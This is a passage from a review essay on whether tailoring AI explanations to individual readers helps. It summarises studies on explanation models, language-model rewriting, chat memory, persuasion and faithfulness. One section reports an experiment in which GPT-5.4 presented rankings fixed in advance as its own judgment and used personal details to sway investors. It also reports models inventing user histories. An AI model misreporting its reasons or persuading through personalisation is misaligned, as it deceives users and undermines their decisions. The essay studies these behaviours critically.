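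The robot's model contains facts about the current situation, general rules, information about the user, and a memory of earlier interactions. To answer, the robot would look through the facts and rules behind its decision and leave out those the owner probably already knows. If they had discussed the size of the cake that morning, the robot would leave that out and mention the temperature on the patio.

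This method suits systems that reason with explicit facts and rules. Spillner and colleagues think it could extend to machine learning, but a neural network has no list of beliefs to compare with the owner's. The robot can also guess wrong about what the owner knows, so if the owner wasn't listening that morning, the answer will leave out information they needed.

Designers can instead model how people in general read an explanation. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, built CoXAM, a program that simulates people using two kinds of global explanation. Weights are numbers that people multiply by the inputs before adding up the results, as in the lender's formula. Rules form a decision tree, a branching series of questions such as whether the debt ratio is above 25 per cent. CoXAM estimates how well people would do with each kind, so designers can compare the two before recruiting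 participants, but it doesn't choose an explanation for an individual.

The researchers first listened to 24 students think aloud and identified seven strategies. To predict the AI's answer from weights, some students did rough arithmetic, while others went by which inputs looked high and whether they counted for or against. When the explanation gave rules as a decision tree, students followed it branch by branch. The other four strategies were for changing one input to get a different answer from the AI. Students did the arithmetic backwards, estimated the change by feel, pushed an input past one of the tree's thresholds, or repeated a change they had made before.

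CoXAM's simulated people can forget. Each remembered item, such as the weight for income, has an activation:

activation = ln(sum of 1 ÷ √time since each use) − mismatches + random noise

Mismatches count the ways the item differs from what the person is trying to recall. With no mismatches and no noise, a weight that someone used twice, 4 and 100 seconds ago, has an activation of ln(0.5 + 0.1), or about −0.5. A weight they used once, 100 seconds ago, has an activation of ln(0.1), or about −2.3. A person whose threshold for recall is −1 would recall the first weight but not the second.

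The simulated person then judges how clearly the inputs point to one answer. For weights, this strength of evidence is the size of the total divided by the sum of the sizes of the contributions. Contributions of −2, −4 and −6 all point the same way, so the strength is 12 ÷ 12 = 1. Contributions of +5, −1 and −6 mostly cancel out, so the strength is 2 ÷ 12, or about 0.17. Weaker evidence makes the simulated person slower and more likely to be wrong.

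Finally, CoXAM chooses a strategy by weighing accuracy against effort:

value = chance of being right − cost of time × expected time

If a strategy's value is its accuracy minus 0.01 for each second it takes, a strategy that is right 73 per cent of the time and takes 11 seconds has a value of 0.62. One that is right 72 per cent of the time and takes 9 seconds has a value of 0.63, so the simulated person prefers it despite its lower accuracy.

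Rawshan and colleagues tested the model against 340 people online, who worked with an AI that classified either wines or mushrooms from six measurements. The participants received explanations in the form of weights, rules or a mixture of the two. Each person predicted the AI's answer 40 times and then tried 40 times to change it by altering one measurement, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory. The paper reports 27,600 trials, although 340 people with 80 trials each would make 27,200.

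Neither rules nor weights always worked better. For mushrooms, people who could see the explanation predicted the AI's answer correctly 78.7 per cent of the time with rules and 65.6 per cent with weights. For wine, people working from memory did better with weights (72.3 per cent) than with rules (63.9 per cent). Rules were much more useful when people could see them than when they had to remember them, while weights worked about equally well either way. People were less successful at changing the AI's answer than at predicting it. For wine, they succeeded 43.6 per cent of the time with weights and 26.8 per cent with rules, and for mushrooms the difference was not significant. A lender choosing between a formula and a tree should therefore consider whether officers will keep the explanation open while they work.

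CoXAM reproduced these patterns fairly well. Across conditions, its accuracy correlated with people's at 0.91 for predicting the AI's answer and 0.72 for changing it. But the researchers had first fitted CoXAM's settings to each participant's responses, so the match is weaker evidence that it could predict how people will handle an explanation nobody has tried. Rawshan and colleagues recommend confirming its results with real users.

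The CoXAM researchers excluded another 300 people who failed a short comprehension test, nearly half of everyone they recruited. The results therefore leave out the people who struggle most with weights and rules, and a model built on the rest may overestimate how well the general public would do. Using CoXAM to tailor explanations to individuals would be harder still, because the researchers used 40 predictions from each person to estimate their memory and patience, and few loan applicants would make that many before reading a letter.

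### Rewriting with a language model

A language model can turn a list of attributions into prose for almost any reader. *PONTE* (Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this while limiting what the language model can change. A conventional method, such as SHAP or a counterfactual generator, first produces the technical explanation. The language model then puts that explanation into words, without having to work out the reasons for the prediction itself.

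PONTE stores four preferences for each user as numbers from 0 to 1:

- technicality, from plain words to specialist terms and figures
- verbosity, from short statements to flowing prose
- depth, from separate factors to how they work together
- actionability, from describing the decision to advising what to do next.

PONTE starts each new user with the preferences of a typical person in their role, such as a loan applicant or a bank officer. Its explanations are tailored to the role at first and become personal only as the user gives feedback.

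The language model receives the preferences and the technical explanation, with labels on the figures, and writes a draft. An optional step retrieves passages from approved documents, such as financial regulations, to support any claims that go beyond the technical explanation.

PONTE then checks the draft. A program extracts the numbers and compares them with the originals, allowing a difference of 0.05. It also checks that the draft mentions every input the counterfactual changes. A language model scores the style on the four preferences. If a check fails, PONTE returns the draft with a description of the problem, and the language model tries again, up to ten times.

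Once the user has read the explanation, they can comment in ordinary language. Another step converts the comment into a change between −1 and 1 for each preference, and PONTE updates the profile:

new preference = old preference + 0.2 × change

PONTE keeps each preference between 0 and 1. Suppose an applicant has a verbosity of 0.5 and an actionability of 0.7, and complains that the letter is too long and lacks advice on what to do. If PONTE scores this as −1 for verbosity and +1 for actionability, the preferences become 0.3 and 0.9. These small steps prevent one irritable comment from changing the next letter too much, but a user who wants to move a preference from 0 to 1 needs at least five rounds.

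Vineis and colleagues tested PONTE on loan defaults and diabetes risk, using two language models, and compared its explanations with single drafts from the same models. The single drafts got the figures right in 96 to 99 per cent of cases, and PONTE raised this to 100 per cent. The share of explanations that included everything necessary rose from 80–95 per cent to 97–99 per cent. Style improved most. One model's diabetes explanations matched the requested style 39 per cent of the time in single drafts and 94 per cent of the time with PONTE.

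These gains arise partly because PONTE rewrites a draft until it passes the same kinds of check that produce the scores. The program compares the text with the output of SHAP or the counterfactual generator, so a draft can pass even when that output misrepresents the model. Vineis and colleagues assume that the output is reliable.

The tests with people were small. Three people played assigned roles and gave feedback until the preferences matched their role. This took an average of two rounds for loans and 2.33 for diabetes, excluding the quarter of diabetes attempts that failed. Another 17 people played patients, clinicians, loan applicants and bank officers, and rated the style of explanations written for those roles. Their ratings were close to the intended style, especially for technicality and less so for depth. Most found the explanations clear and satisfactory, though the four with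 a background in economics or finance were less enthusiastic.

This is decent evidence that PONTE can produce the style it aims for, but nobody tested whether the style helped readers understand the model or make better decisions. None of the 17 readers had just been refused a loan, either. A computer scientist playing an applicant may ask for a "simple" letter and still understand terms that a real applicant wouldn't.

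### Plan explanations that adapt themselves

PONTE waits for users to comment. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces COMPASS, a system that also estimates how attentive users are. COMPASS explains plans that divide work between robots and people, for example on a building site. It chooses between two levels of detail, two tones and three formats, and a language model writes the explanation to match.

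The choice depends on the user's profile (AI expert, domain expert in finance or administration, or non-expert), on which explanations people with that profile have accepted or rejected, and on a prediction of the user's attention and understanding. COMPASS treats the user's true mental state as hidden. It works with probabilities for each possible state and picks the style with the highest expected acceptance. To estimate how often a profile accepts a certain option, it uses

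estimated acceptance = (accepted + 1) ÷ (accepted + rejected + 2)

In one demonstration, AI experts had accepted explanations written in paragraphs 29 times and rejected them 8 times, giving an estimated acceptance rate of 30 ÷ 39, or 77 per cent. After more feedback, the totals were 34 acceptances and 57 rejections, and the estimate fell to 35 ÷ 93, or 38 per cent. COMPASS then switched to a step-by-step list. When the same expert returned after a long day and their predicted attention was lower, it switched to a few bullet points.

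The scenario was constructed, and COMPASS assumes that another system can predict attention. The rule also learns which explanations people accept, and these may not be the ones they understand. A tired expert might accept a short explanation that leaves out the plan's main risk.

Vázquez and colleagues tested whether readers could notice the tailoring. Five computer scientists read 72 explanations and tried to identify which of three user profiles each was written for. They were right in 49.8 per cent of cases for building plans and 62.4 per cent for farming plans, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing. They did best with farming explanations for AI experts, at 90 per cent, but recognised only 23.3 per cent of those for non-experts. Vázquez and colleagues suspect that technical terms in the plans, such as "Pareto optimality", made even these texts seem to be for experts.

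These percentages are weak evidence of usefulness, because the raters were guessing whom a text was for, not using it to judge a plan, and none of them came from finance. An expert may find an explanation full of equations useless even if raters easily recognise its audience, and a plain explanation could be excellent for a non-expert even if raters assume it is for someone else. The low score for non-experts is more worrying, because a text that seems too technical to a computer scientist is unlikely to suit a non-expert.

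In a separate survey, 32 people rated an initial explanation, chose the detail, tone and format they preferred, and rated a new version. For the building plans, AI experts raised 21 of their 45 ratings and lowered 10. Non-experts raised 16 of 39 and lowered 13, which is close to no net change. The four domain experts raised 3 of their 12 ratings and lowered 7. The new versions followed people's stated choices, so the results don't show that COMPASS can work out those choices by itself.

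### The same refusal for two readers

The refused loan shows what a rewrite may change. Both versions below use the same attributions. The applicant's version might read:

> We have not approved your loan. You scored 38 points and needed 45. Compared with our average applicant, you lost the most points for the size of your debts relative to your income, and the second most for having fewer years in work. Your income also lowered your score, but by less.

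The loan officer's version might read:

> The application is refused because it scored 38, below the threshold of 45. The average applicant scores 50. Compared with that average, this applicant lost 2 points for income (40,000 against 44,000), 4 for years employed (3 against 5) and 6 for debt ratio (30 per cent against 20).

| | Applicant | Officer | May it differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Everyday terms | Lending terms | Yes |
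| Order of reasons | Largest first | As on the application form | Yes |
| Selection | No individual attributions | All attributions and input values | Yes, if the main reason stays in |
| Score and threshold | 38 and 45 | 38 and 45 | No |
| Point of comparison | The average applicant | The average applicant | No |
| Relative size of the reasons | Debt, then work, then income | Debt, then work, then income | No |

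Simplifying an explanation can introduce errors that go unnoticed. A language model might shorten the applicant's letter to "You have too much debt to get a loan". That is false, because the lender would approve someone with the same debt ratio and years in work if their income were 54,000. PONTE's check of the figures wouldn't catch the error, because the sentence contains no figures.

Advice is risky for a similar reason. An applicant with a high setting for actionability will want to know what to do, and the attributions seem to suggest lowering the debt ratio to the average, which wouldn't be enough. The rewrite also needs a counterfactual as input to give the correct advice, which is to lower the debt ratio to 18 per cent or less.

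Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) argue in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* that professionals often need to know why a recommendation makes sense, rather than how an algorithm reached it. They drew on earlier research and on interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts. If a system recommended a change in medication, for example, the explanation would include medical reasoning and the patient's circumstances, either alongside feature attributions or in place of them.

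Telling a new loan officer that people with high debts default more often could help, since the officer may not know why lenders worry about debt. But this is a claim about borrowers, and the attributions don't show that it is true or that it is why the formula penalises debt. The lender should give a source for the claim and keep the claim separate from the reasons for the score. Otherwise the officer might think a good argument for refusing the loan describes what the model did.

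### Chat assistants that remember

General chat assistants now adapt their explanations on any subject to what they know about the user. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two ChatGPT settings for this, both of which users can turn off. One covers details that users have asked it to remember, such as a name or a dietary preference. The other lets it draw on past conversations, so someone who once mentioned liking Thai food might get a suggestion for a Thai lunch. Similarly, if an accountant has told ChatGPT about their job, it could use "debt ratio" without defining it when explaining a loan refusal.

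ChatGPT has come to rely less on explicit instructions when saving memories. According to OpenAI, it originally saved a memory only on a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. These memories tended to go out of date. Since April 2025, a background process called "dreaming" has also selected memories from the user's chat history. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's figures for the newest version. Between 2025 and 2026, ChatGPT's score for following users' preferences rose from 55.3 to 71.3 per cent, and its score for recalling facts rose from 67.9 to 82.8 per cent.

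That is a clear improvement, but many preferences are still missed. Inferred memories can also be wrong in ways that stated ones usually aren't. A debt adviser who asks about a client's refusal might get explanations meant for someone with money problems, and a student who asked for simple statistics two years ago may no longer need them. Correcting such memories can take some work. OpenAI warns in its memory FAQ that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and that the same information may remain in files or connected apps.

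Users should not be able to change every part of an explanation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for how its models should behave, sets out a chain of command for conflicting instructions from OpenAI, developers who build products on its models, and users. OpenAI explains in a separate article that each instruction has a level of authority, and that the model should follow the one with higher authority when two conflict. A lender that built its own chatbot could use this to stop applicants from changing the score, the threshold and the attributions, and let them choose only the tone and the amount of detail. But the chain of command is itself an instruction that the model may fail to follow, so the lender would still need to check the figures separately.

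An applicant who takes the refusal letter to a general assistant has less protection. The assistant may have a lot of information about the applicant, but all it has about the lender's model is what the letter contains. It can define a debt ratio in terms that suit an accountant or a taxi driver. But if the letter doesn't give the reasons for the score, the assistant can only guess at them, and it may tailor that guess closely to the reader.

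## Whether tailored explanations help, and what they risk

To test whether tailoring helps, researchers have to compare people who get an explanation fitted to them with people who get either a uniform explanation or one fitted to somebody else. At least six studies from 2024 to 2026 made roughly this comparison. Four measured how well people understood, learned or decided, one measured how often they changed their minds, and one measured only their satisfaction.

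### Understanding and learning

The clearest result in favour of tailoring comes from an experiment that varied only the order of an explanation's sentences. In *Learning from How Users Interpret*, Munduku and Negre (2026) first asked 122 people to write about four offers, such as a phone plan and a meal-kit delivery. Each offer came with six facts about things like price, location and availability, and software estimated which kinds of fact each person emphasised. The participants then read why a system recommended a film, an exhibition, a cooking workshop and a concert. Each explanation had six short sentences, and participants answered two multiple-choice questions about it once the text had disappeared.

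| How the researchers ordered the sentences | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| By the reader's own profile | 86.5% |
| By another participant's profile | 66.0% |
| By the average profile | 63.9% |
| By a language model that had the reader's profile | 73.0% |

Using another participant's profile is a good control, because the same sorting rule produced both orders and only the fit to the reader differed. But a gain of 20 percentage points is surprisingly large for reordering six sentences that people saw for about 40 seconds. Participants also answered from memory, whereas a loan applicant can reread the letter. The study also didn't test an order chosen by a good writer. The average profile did no better than a stranger's, so it was probably a poor substitute for the best single explanation. The result needs repeating with a stronger uniform version and with people other than unpaid volunteers,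 many of them from university lecture halls.

Cristina Conati's group at the University of British Columbia first looked for traits that affected how students responded to explanations, then designed explanations around those traits. The group's tutoring program teaches a method for solving constraint satisfaction problems (puzzles such as scheduling exams without clashes). It gives students hints and can explain why it chose them. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) compared 24 students who had opened explanations with 17 whose version of the program had none. Students low in conscientiousness learned more with explanations than without them, while highly conscientious students learned less. Students with a low need for cognition (those less inclined to enjoy effortful thinking) paid less attention to the explanations.

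A reversal like the one for conscientiousness could justify tailoring. But the groups were tiny, and the researchers left out six students who had access to explanations but never opened one, which may have made the groups less comparable.

Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, then recruited students who scored low on both traits. For 20 of them, the first page of the explanation opened automatically with each hint, and a message encouraged them to keep reading if they closed it within 27 seconds. Another 16 had to click a button to see any explanation. The first group achieved about 70 per cent of the possible improvement between tests taken before and after the session, and the second group achieved about 20 per cent.

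That is a difference of almost three standard deviations, more than five times the benefit that Haag found for explained AI advice over no help at all. The true effect is probably smaller. The experiment also can't show that matching the explanations to the students mattered, because no students who scored high on the traits took part. Opening explanations automatically might help everyone, which would make it a better default. The main reason to doubt this is the earlier finding that conscientious students learned less with explanations. Another problem is that the two students in the comparison group who spent longest on the later pages of the explanations learned very little.

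Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tailored explanations to a mistake users were likely to make instead of to a user's trait. Their 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people such as Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants stronger muscles and more flexibility. The AI recommended pilates. An ordinary explanation listed everything in its favour, including that it suits Natalie's fitness and takes place indoors. The contrastive explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility. The researchers predicted this mistake from other people's answers.

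Participants then chose exercises without any help. The table shows their scores, adjusted for how well they did at the start.

| Earlier help | Correct choices afterwards |
|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own first choice | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted mistake | 47% |

People learned significantly more from the contrast with the predicted mistake than from the ordinary explanation (p = 0.02). That contrast was user-centric but not tailored, because the mistake was predicted for the average person and everyone in that group saw the same text about Natalie. Only the contrast with a person's own first choice was tailored to the individual, and people didn't learn significantly more from it than from the ordinary explanation.

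That comparison is a little unfair to tailoring, because those participants had to commit to an answer before reading why it was wrong, and they reported feeling less competent than people who got the ordinary explanation. Buçinca and colleagues think that modeling each person's misconceptions could work better than modeling the average person's. This is plausible because people's choices of exercise varied a lot, but the experiment didn't test it.

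### Decisions made with AI advice

*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested a program that chooses what help to give people on a similar exercise task. For each question, the program could offer a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, help on request, or nothing. It learned from the records of 142 earlier participants which kind of help worked best in which circumstances, including whether the person had a high or low need for cognition. One version was trained to promote correct decisions and another to promote participants' learning. The researchers tested both versions on 316 people, and then on 964 people with more kinds of fixed help for comparison.

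In both experiments, people with high and low need for cognition made better decisions with the version that aimed for correct decisions than when they got a recommendation and explanation every time. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition were right 75 per cent of the time with this version, compared with 71 per cent for the AI alone and 59 per cent for people alone.

But little of this gain seems to come from tailoring the help to each person. The program mostly learned to withhold advice when the AI was wrong, and the help it chose didn't differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.10). A lender could try the same thing with all its loan officers by hiding the model's low-confidence scores, provided that the model's confidence tends to be low when it is wrong.

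The version designed to improve learning treated the two groups differently, for example by more often giving people with a low need for cognition an explanation without a recommendation. Yet neither group learned significantly more with it than with fixed help. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more from it than from the version designed to improve decisions, but the larger second experiment didn't repeat this result. Nobody received the help chosen for the opposite group, so the experiments couldn't isolate the effect of matching help to people's need for cognition.

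In the second experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more when they always got explanations without recommendations, but they also followed more of the AI's wrong advice. The best help for them can therefore depend on whether the aim is to get the immediate decision right or to improve their own judgment.

None of the six studies showed that tailoring explanations helped people reject more of an AI's wrong advice. In the 2025 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people followed about 58 per cent of the wrong suggestions with the ordinary explanation, 58 per cent with the one based on a predicted mistake and 59 per cent with the one based on their own first choice. The fourth premise of the argument for tailoring therefore has almost no direct support as it applies to appropriate reliance. The evidence that tailoring improves understanding is better, but it rests heavily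 on one experiment about the order of sentences.

### Liking an explanation and benefiting from it

Some studies of tailoring measure only whether people like the result. In *ExPerT* (2026), 16 people rated a language model's answers to questions they had asked earlier. They were more satisfied with answers tailored to their expertise than with untailored ones, but the ratings don't measure whether they understood more. Bahel and colleagues describe a simulated system for managing a speech impairment, where patients preferred less detailed explanations and clinicians preferred more detailed ones. Advocates of tailoring by role would expect this, but it doesn't establish that patients would manage their condition better with less detail.

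Tintarev and Masthoff found in a 2012 paper, cited by Munduku and Negre, that personalising explanations of recommendations could make people more satisfied while making their decisions less effective.

People's impressions are sometimes right. When Munduku and Negre put an explanation's sentences in the reader's own order, 63 per cent of readers fully agreed that they had understood it, compared with 33 per cent for a stranger's order, and they had in fact understood it better. But the students whose explanations opened automatically learned more, even though they tended to find the explanations more confusing and distracting. Since opinions don't always match understanding, designers have to test understanding directly, even if they let users choose their own explanations, because users will presumably choose the ones they like.

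### Losing faithfulness

Simplifying an explanation can make it false, as in the refusal letter that gave debt as the only reason. Personalising it adds another risk, because the writer needs details about the reader and may invent them. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) reports that when a prompt didn't include a user's preferences, the language model sometimes made up a viewing history or a favourite film genre. A refusal letter personalised this way might mention "your recent missed payments" to someone who has never missed one.

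A language model may also give reasons that played no part in producing its answer. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, note that prompting a model to explain itself doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. Unfaithful reasons can still be convincing. In an experiment by Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), *Annie, Are You Okay?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 discussed three pharmaceutical companies with 240 American investors and recommended a ranking. The researchers had fixed each ranking in advance by rotating through the six possible orders, and told the model to present it as its own judgment. The model argued for the assigned ranking in every conversation, using real market data.

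The model was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't measure how often models misreport their reasons when nobody asks them to. But investors had no way to tell from the arguments that the ranking came from a rota.

This objection also applies to uniform explanations, since any short explanation leaves things out. A lender can reduce the risk by keeping the reasons separate from the wording, as PONTE does. Bove and colleagues recommend checking faithfulness before anything else, partly because developers can do it without involving users.

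Tailored explanations require more checking. If each of PONTE's four style settings had only five levels, there would be 625 possible styles, more than anyone at the lender would read. The lender could instead show readers a sample of letters and ask whether someone with the same debt ratio and years in work, but an income of 54,000, would have got the loan. If many readers wrongly say no, the letter is misleading, even if every sentence is true.

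### Persuading instead of informing

An explanation that fits a person's circumstances or beliefs may convince them for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice. Rahman, Cowan and Desai tested this by having the investors rank the three companies before and after talking to the AI. For half of the investors, the AI tied its arguments to facts about their lives, such as their job, age, income and values. The other half got the same evidence in the same order without the personal references.

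With personal arguments, 59.2 per cent of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 per cent without them. They also moved closer to the AI's ranking, by an average of 1.48 points compared with 0.98, on a scale where the greatest possible distance is 4. Matching the AI's tone to people's personalities had a smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

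The companies were all reasonable investments, so no ranking was objectively right and the experiment can't show that people decided badly. But the assigned rankings were unrelated to the investors, so the personal arguments can't have steered each person towards the companies that suited them. Personal arguments didn't significantly change how likely people said they were to invest in each company, so the effect on what they would buy might be smaller.

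People who got the personal arguments noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced, but they didn't rate the AI as significantly more correct or trustworthy. Telling people that an explanation is personalised may therefore not protect them, and a trust questionnaire would have missed the effect.

Personalisation may be most persuasive when a system's recommendations are weak. In *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (2025), Silva and colleagues showed 94 people generic and personalised ChatGPT explanations for film recommendations. The personalised ones were more persuasive in low-confidence cases, and people thought them more effective when the recommendations were less relevant.

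Personal facts can also be good reasons. For example, someone about to retire should probably worry more about a risky investment. In a refusal letter, the lender could use personal data to choose the most practical counterfactual. It shouldn't use that data to make the decision sound kinder, such as by telling a parent of two that a smaller loan would be easier on the family budget when the formula doesn't consider children.

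An explanation can also inform people without persuading them. In Munduku and Negre's experiment, putting the sentences in the reader's own order improved comprehension but did not make people more likely to accept the recommendation (39 per cent accepted it, compared with 41 to 46 per cent in the other groups). Researchers can check for persuasion more directly by including cases where the AI is wrong.

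### Personal data and unequal quality

Personalisation requires information that people may not expect a system to collect. The system in *ExPerT* estimated users' expertise from their questions and the way they typed. People were about as satisfied with answers based on this estimate as with answers based on what they said about their own expertise, and the small difference could easily be chance. A designer who can ask users about their expertise therefore has little reason to monitor how they type.

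Simple categories can also be poor guides to what someone knows. In *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to explain things like why leaves change colour for people with an elementary, high school or graduate education. Raters who didn't know the intended level identified it for only about half of the explanations, compared with 79 per cent for explanations the researchers found on the web. Most of GPT-4's explanations seemed to be written for people with a high school education.

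The researchers then tested explanations that did seem to match their intended level on people with different educational backgrounds. Each person first saw a version for a randomly chosen level. They got a harder version if the first told them nothing new, or an easier one if they couldn't connect it to anything familiar. An explanation counted as informative if it told readers something new that they could connect to what they already knew. People with a graduate degree in physics got an informative explanation written for their level for only 19 per cent of questions.

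The version of GPT-4 is from 2023, and current models are probably much better at writing for different readers. But a physics degree is weak evidence of whether someone knows why countries have flags, so even a better model would need to learn more about the person.

In that study, the best-educated people benefited least from explanations tailored to them. Tailoring could also disadvantage applicants who left school early or grew up abroad, if a model that learned this gave them vaguer or less accurate answers. A lender could test for this by asking the model the same question with different user profiles and checking that the facts stay the same. It should also check which users are most easily persuaded. In an exploratory analysis, Rahman, Cowan and Desai found that less experienced investors seemed more susceptible to the AI's arguments.

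A uniform explanation can also serve people unequally. The lay readers in Szymanski and colleagues' study did worse with a chart, and a blind applicant can't use one. This is a reason to test explanations on different groups, whether or not the lender tailors them. The case against collecting personality data is stronger, because there is so little evidence that it helps.

### Comparing and contesting decisions

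Suppose a lender refuses two applicants with identical finances. In its letters, it tells one that their debt is too high compared with the average applicant's, and the other that their income is too low compared with a better-paid colleague's. Both letters are accurate, but the applicants might conclude that the lender used different rules, and they would find it hard to complain together.

Bove and colleagues describe several ways faithful explanations can conflict. LIME and SHAP, for example, can disagree because they make different assumptions. People may take such inconsistencies as evidence that a model is unfair. A company can also choose whichever explanation suits it. If every letter to a young applicant discussed debt and left out years in work, a debt adviser who collected 50 of them would see no sign that the formula favours people with long careers.

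The lender can avoid most of this by adding a second page, in the same format, to every letter. It would list the score, the threshold, the data used and every attribution, measured from the same average applicant. The first page could still differ in language, length and advice. An adviser could compare the second pages of different letters, and an applicant could use theirs to contest the decision. The extra page limits how much tailoring can shorten a letter, but applicants who find the figures off-putting can ignore it.

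### One good explanation with user control

Sceptics would give everyone the same well-tested explanation and let them ask for more. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo and colleagues question whether personalisation is an effective strategy. They also cite earlier work suggesting that people rarely think through each recommendation and explanation, and instead develop general rules about when to follow an AI. If so, tailoring the wording of each explanation to the reader may make little difference.

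The sceptics' approach needs less personal data and lets everyone compare the explanations they received. Buçinca and colleagues' contrastive explanations also give it some support, since they improved people's skills by anticipating a common mistake without using any information about the individual. A lender could similarly find out what most applicants misunderstand about debt ratios and address it in every letter.

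The main weakness of letting users control how much explanation they get is that the people who might benefit most may never ask for more. In Bahel and colleagues' experiment, only 7 of the 16 students who had to click for an explanation ever did so. Of the other nine, three hadn't noticed the button, four saw no need for explanations and two didn't want a distraction. When Buçinca and colleagues offered AI advice on request, people with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy thinking hard, opened it 52 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for people with a low need. User control could therefore widen the gap between the two groups.

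But a system can put the important part of an explanation where people will see it without knowing their personalities. In *Less or More* (2025), 44 people got recommendations on very small screens. Always showing a structured explanation did more for trust and satisfaction than showing or hiding it according to the AI's confidence. People liked the control the adaptive version gave them, but it took extra effort to use. These results again measure opinions, and the system adapted to its own confidence, not to the user. Still, the results are consistent with a design that always shows the main reason and makes only the detail optional.

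On current evidence, the sceptics' approach is the better default for most systems. Clear exceptions include translation, and explanations for people whose tasks differ as much as a developer's and an applicant's. The best argument for tailoring more is the finding, so far based on only 41 students, that explanations helped the less conscientious and hindered the more conscientious. If that reversal is real, no single default would be best for both groups.

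### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would need three groups of loan officers, all using the same model with the same errors. The first group would get the best uniform explanation, with more detail on request. The second would get explanations tailored to each officer. In the third, each officer would get explanations tailored to a randomly chosen colleague, so the group would see the same mix of versions, but not matched to the officers reading them.

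| Result | What the lender should do |
|---|---|
| Tailored beats both uniform and mismatched | Tailor the explanations |
| Tailored beats mismatched but only equals uniform | Keep the uniform explanation, since a good default does as well as a good fit |
| Tailored and mismatched do equally well, and both beat uniform | Find the best version in the mix and give it to everyone |
| Uniform does as well as or better than both | Don't tailor |

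Existing studies leave out at least one of these comparison groups. Munduku and Negre tested mismatched explanations but no strong uniform one. Bahel and colleagues tested a uniform version but no mismatched one, so they can't tell whether their students needed tailoring or just a better default.

The researchers should mainly measure whether the officers rely on the model appropriately. They should also ask each group the same factual questions about the model, to check that tailoring hasn't made the explanations misleading.

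If officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an experiment would need about 390 officers per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, or 20 more correct decisions in every 1,000. The lender should decide beforehand whether a gain of that size would justify collecting the data and checking the extra versions.

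## Obstacles to trustworthy AI that reviews of explainability identify

Reviewers of explainability research identified many obstacles to trustworthy AI and recommended tailored explanations as one remedy. They did so several years before most of the trials that could show whether tailoring helps, which date from 2024 or later. Some of the obstacles, such as missing definitions and a shortage of studies with people, also make it hard to find out whether tailoring works.

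### The early reviews

Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI): A Systematic Meta-Survey of Current Challenges and Future Opportunities*, mainly reviewed other reviews. They searched eight databases in February 2021, selected 58 papers and sorted the challenges these papers described. The most common, raised by 23 of the papers, was a lack of formal definitions and measures. Researchers hadn't agreed on what an explanation is, and without a definition of interpretability they couldn't tell whether a new method explained a model better than an old one.

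Nine of the 58 papers discussed users' experience and expertise, and Saeed and Omlin concluded from these that it is "crucial to tailor explanations based on user experience and expertise". But the points they took from the nine papers are about what designers had neglected or ought to try, not results from tests of tailoring. For example, one paper observed that early expert systems generally ignored users' knowledge and goals, and another suggested using diary studies and interviews to follow how people's goals change.

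Two years later, Ali and colleagues published a much larger review, which has more than 1,200 citations in Scopus. They found 3,790 articles and narrowed them to 410. They left out unsupervised learning and reinforcement learning, so their conclusions mainly concern models that learn from labelled examples. Of the 410 articles, 126 proposed ways to explain a model after training, and 58 were about assessing explanations.

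Ali and colleagues divided the concerns about explainable AI into those of users, applications and governments. On users, they argued that most research serves developers, and that ordinary people and specialists need different levels of explanation. On governments, they described a growing demand for AI systems that someone can audit and hold to account.

Ali and colleagues argue that trust matters most where AI decisions could endanger lives. They give the example of a vote at a machine-learning conference in 2018, where the audience had to choose between a human surgeon whose patients had a 15 per cent risk of dying and a robot with a 2 per cent failure rate. All but one person chose the human. They suggest that good explanations from the robot might have changed the result.

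That is possible, but nobody offered the audience an explanation, so the vote isn't evidence that one would have helped. People may have doubted the 2 per cent figure, or wanted someone who could take responsibility if the operation went wrong. Evidence from thousands of operations would address doubts about the figure better than explaining how the robot chooses where to cut, but neither would give people someone to take responsibility.

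Ali and colleagues wrote that researchers had already proposed plenty of explainability methods without considering whether these met the needs of the intended audience. They also concluded that explainability is necessary but not sufficient for trustworthy AI, because a system must also be fair, robust, secure and respectful of privacy.

In a manifesto by Longo and colleagues, 19 researchers from fields including computer science, philosophy and psychology agreed on 27 open problems and sorted them into nine groups. The manifesto covers many of the same obstacles as the review by Ali and colleagues. Four people helped write both papers, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two groups were independent.

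The manifesto makes some unusual suggestions, such as letting users define the concepts that an explanation refers to. It also suggests fitting explanations to the system as well as the user, so that a less trustworthy system has to give long justifications for its decisions while a highly trustworthy one can give short ones. This might give people more to check when checking matters most. But explanations often make people follow wrong advice as well as right advice, so a long justification could also make a poor system more persuasive.

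### Reviews from 2024 to 2026

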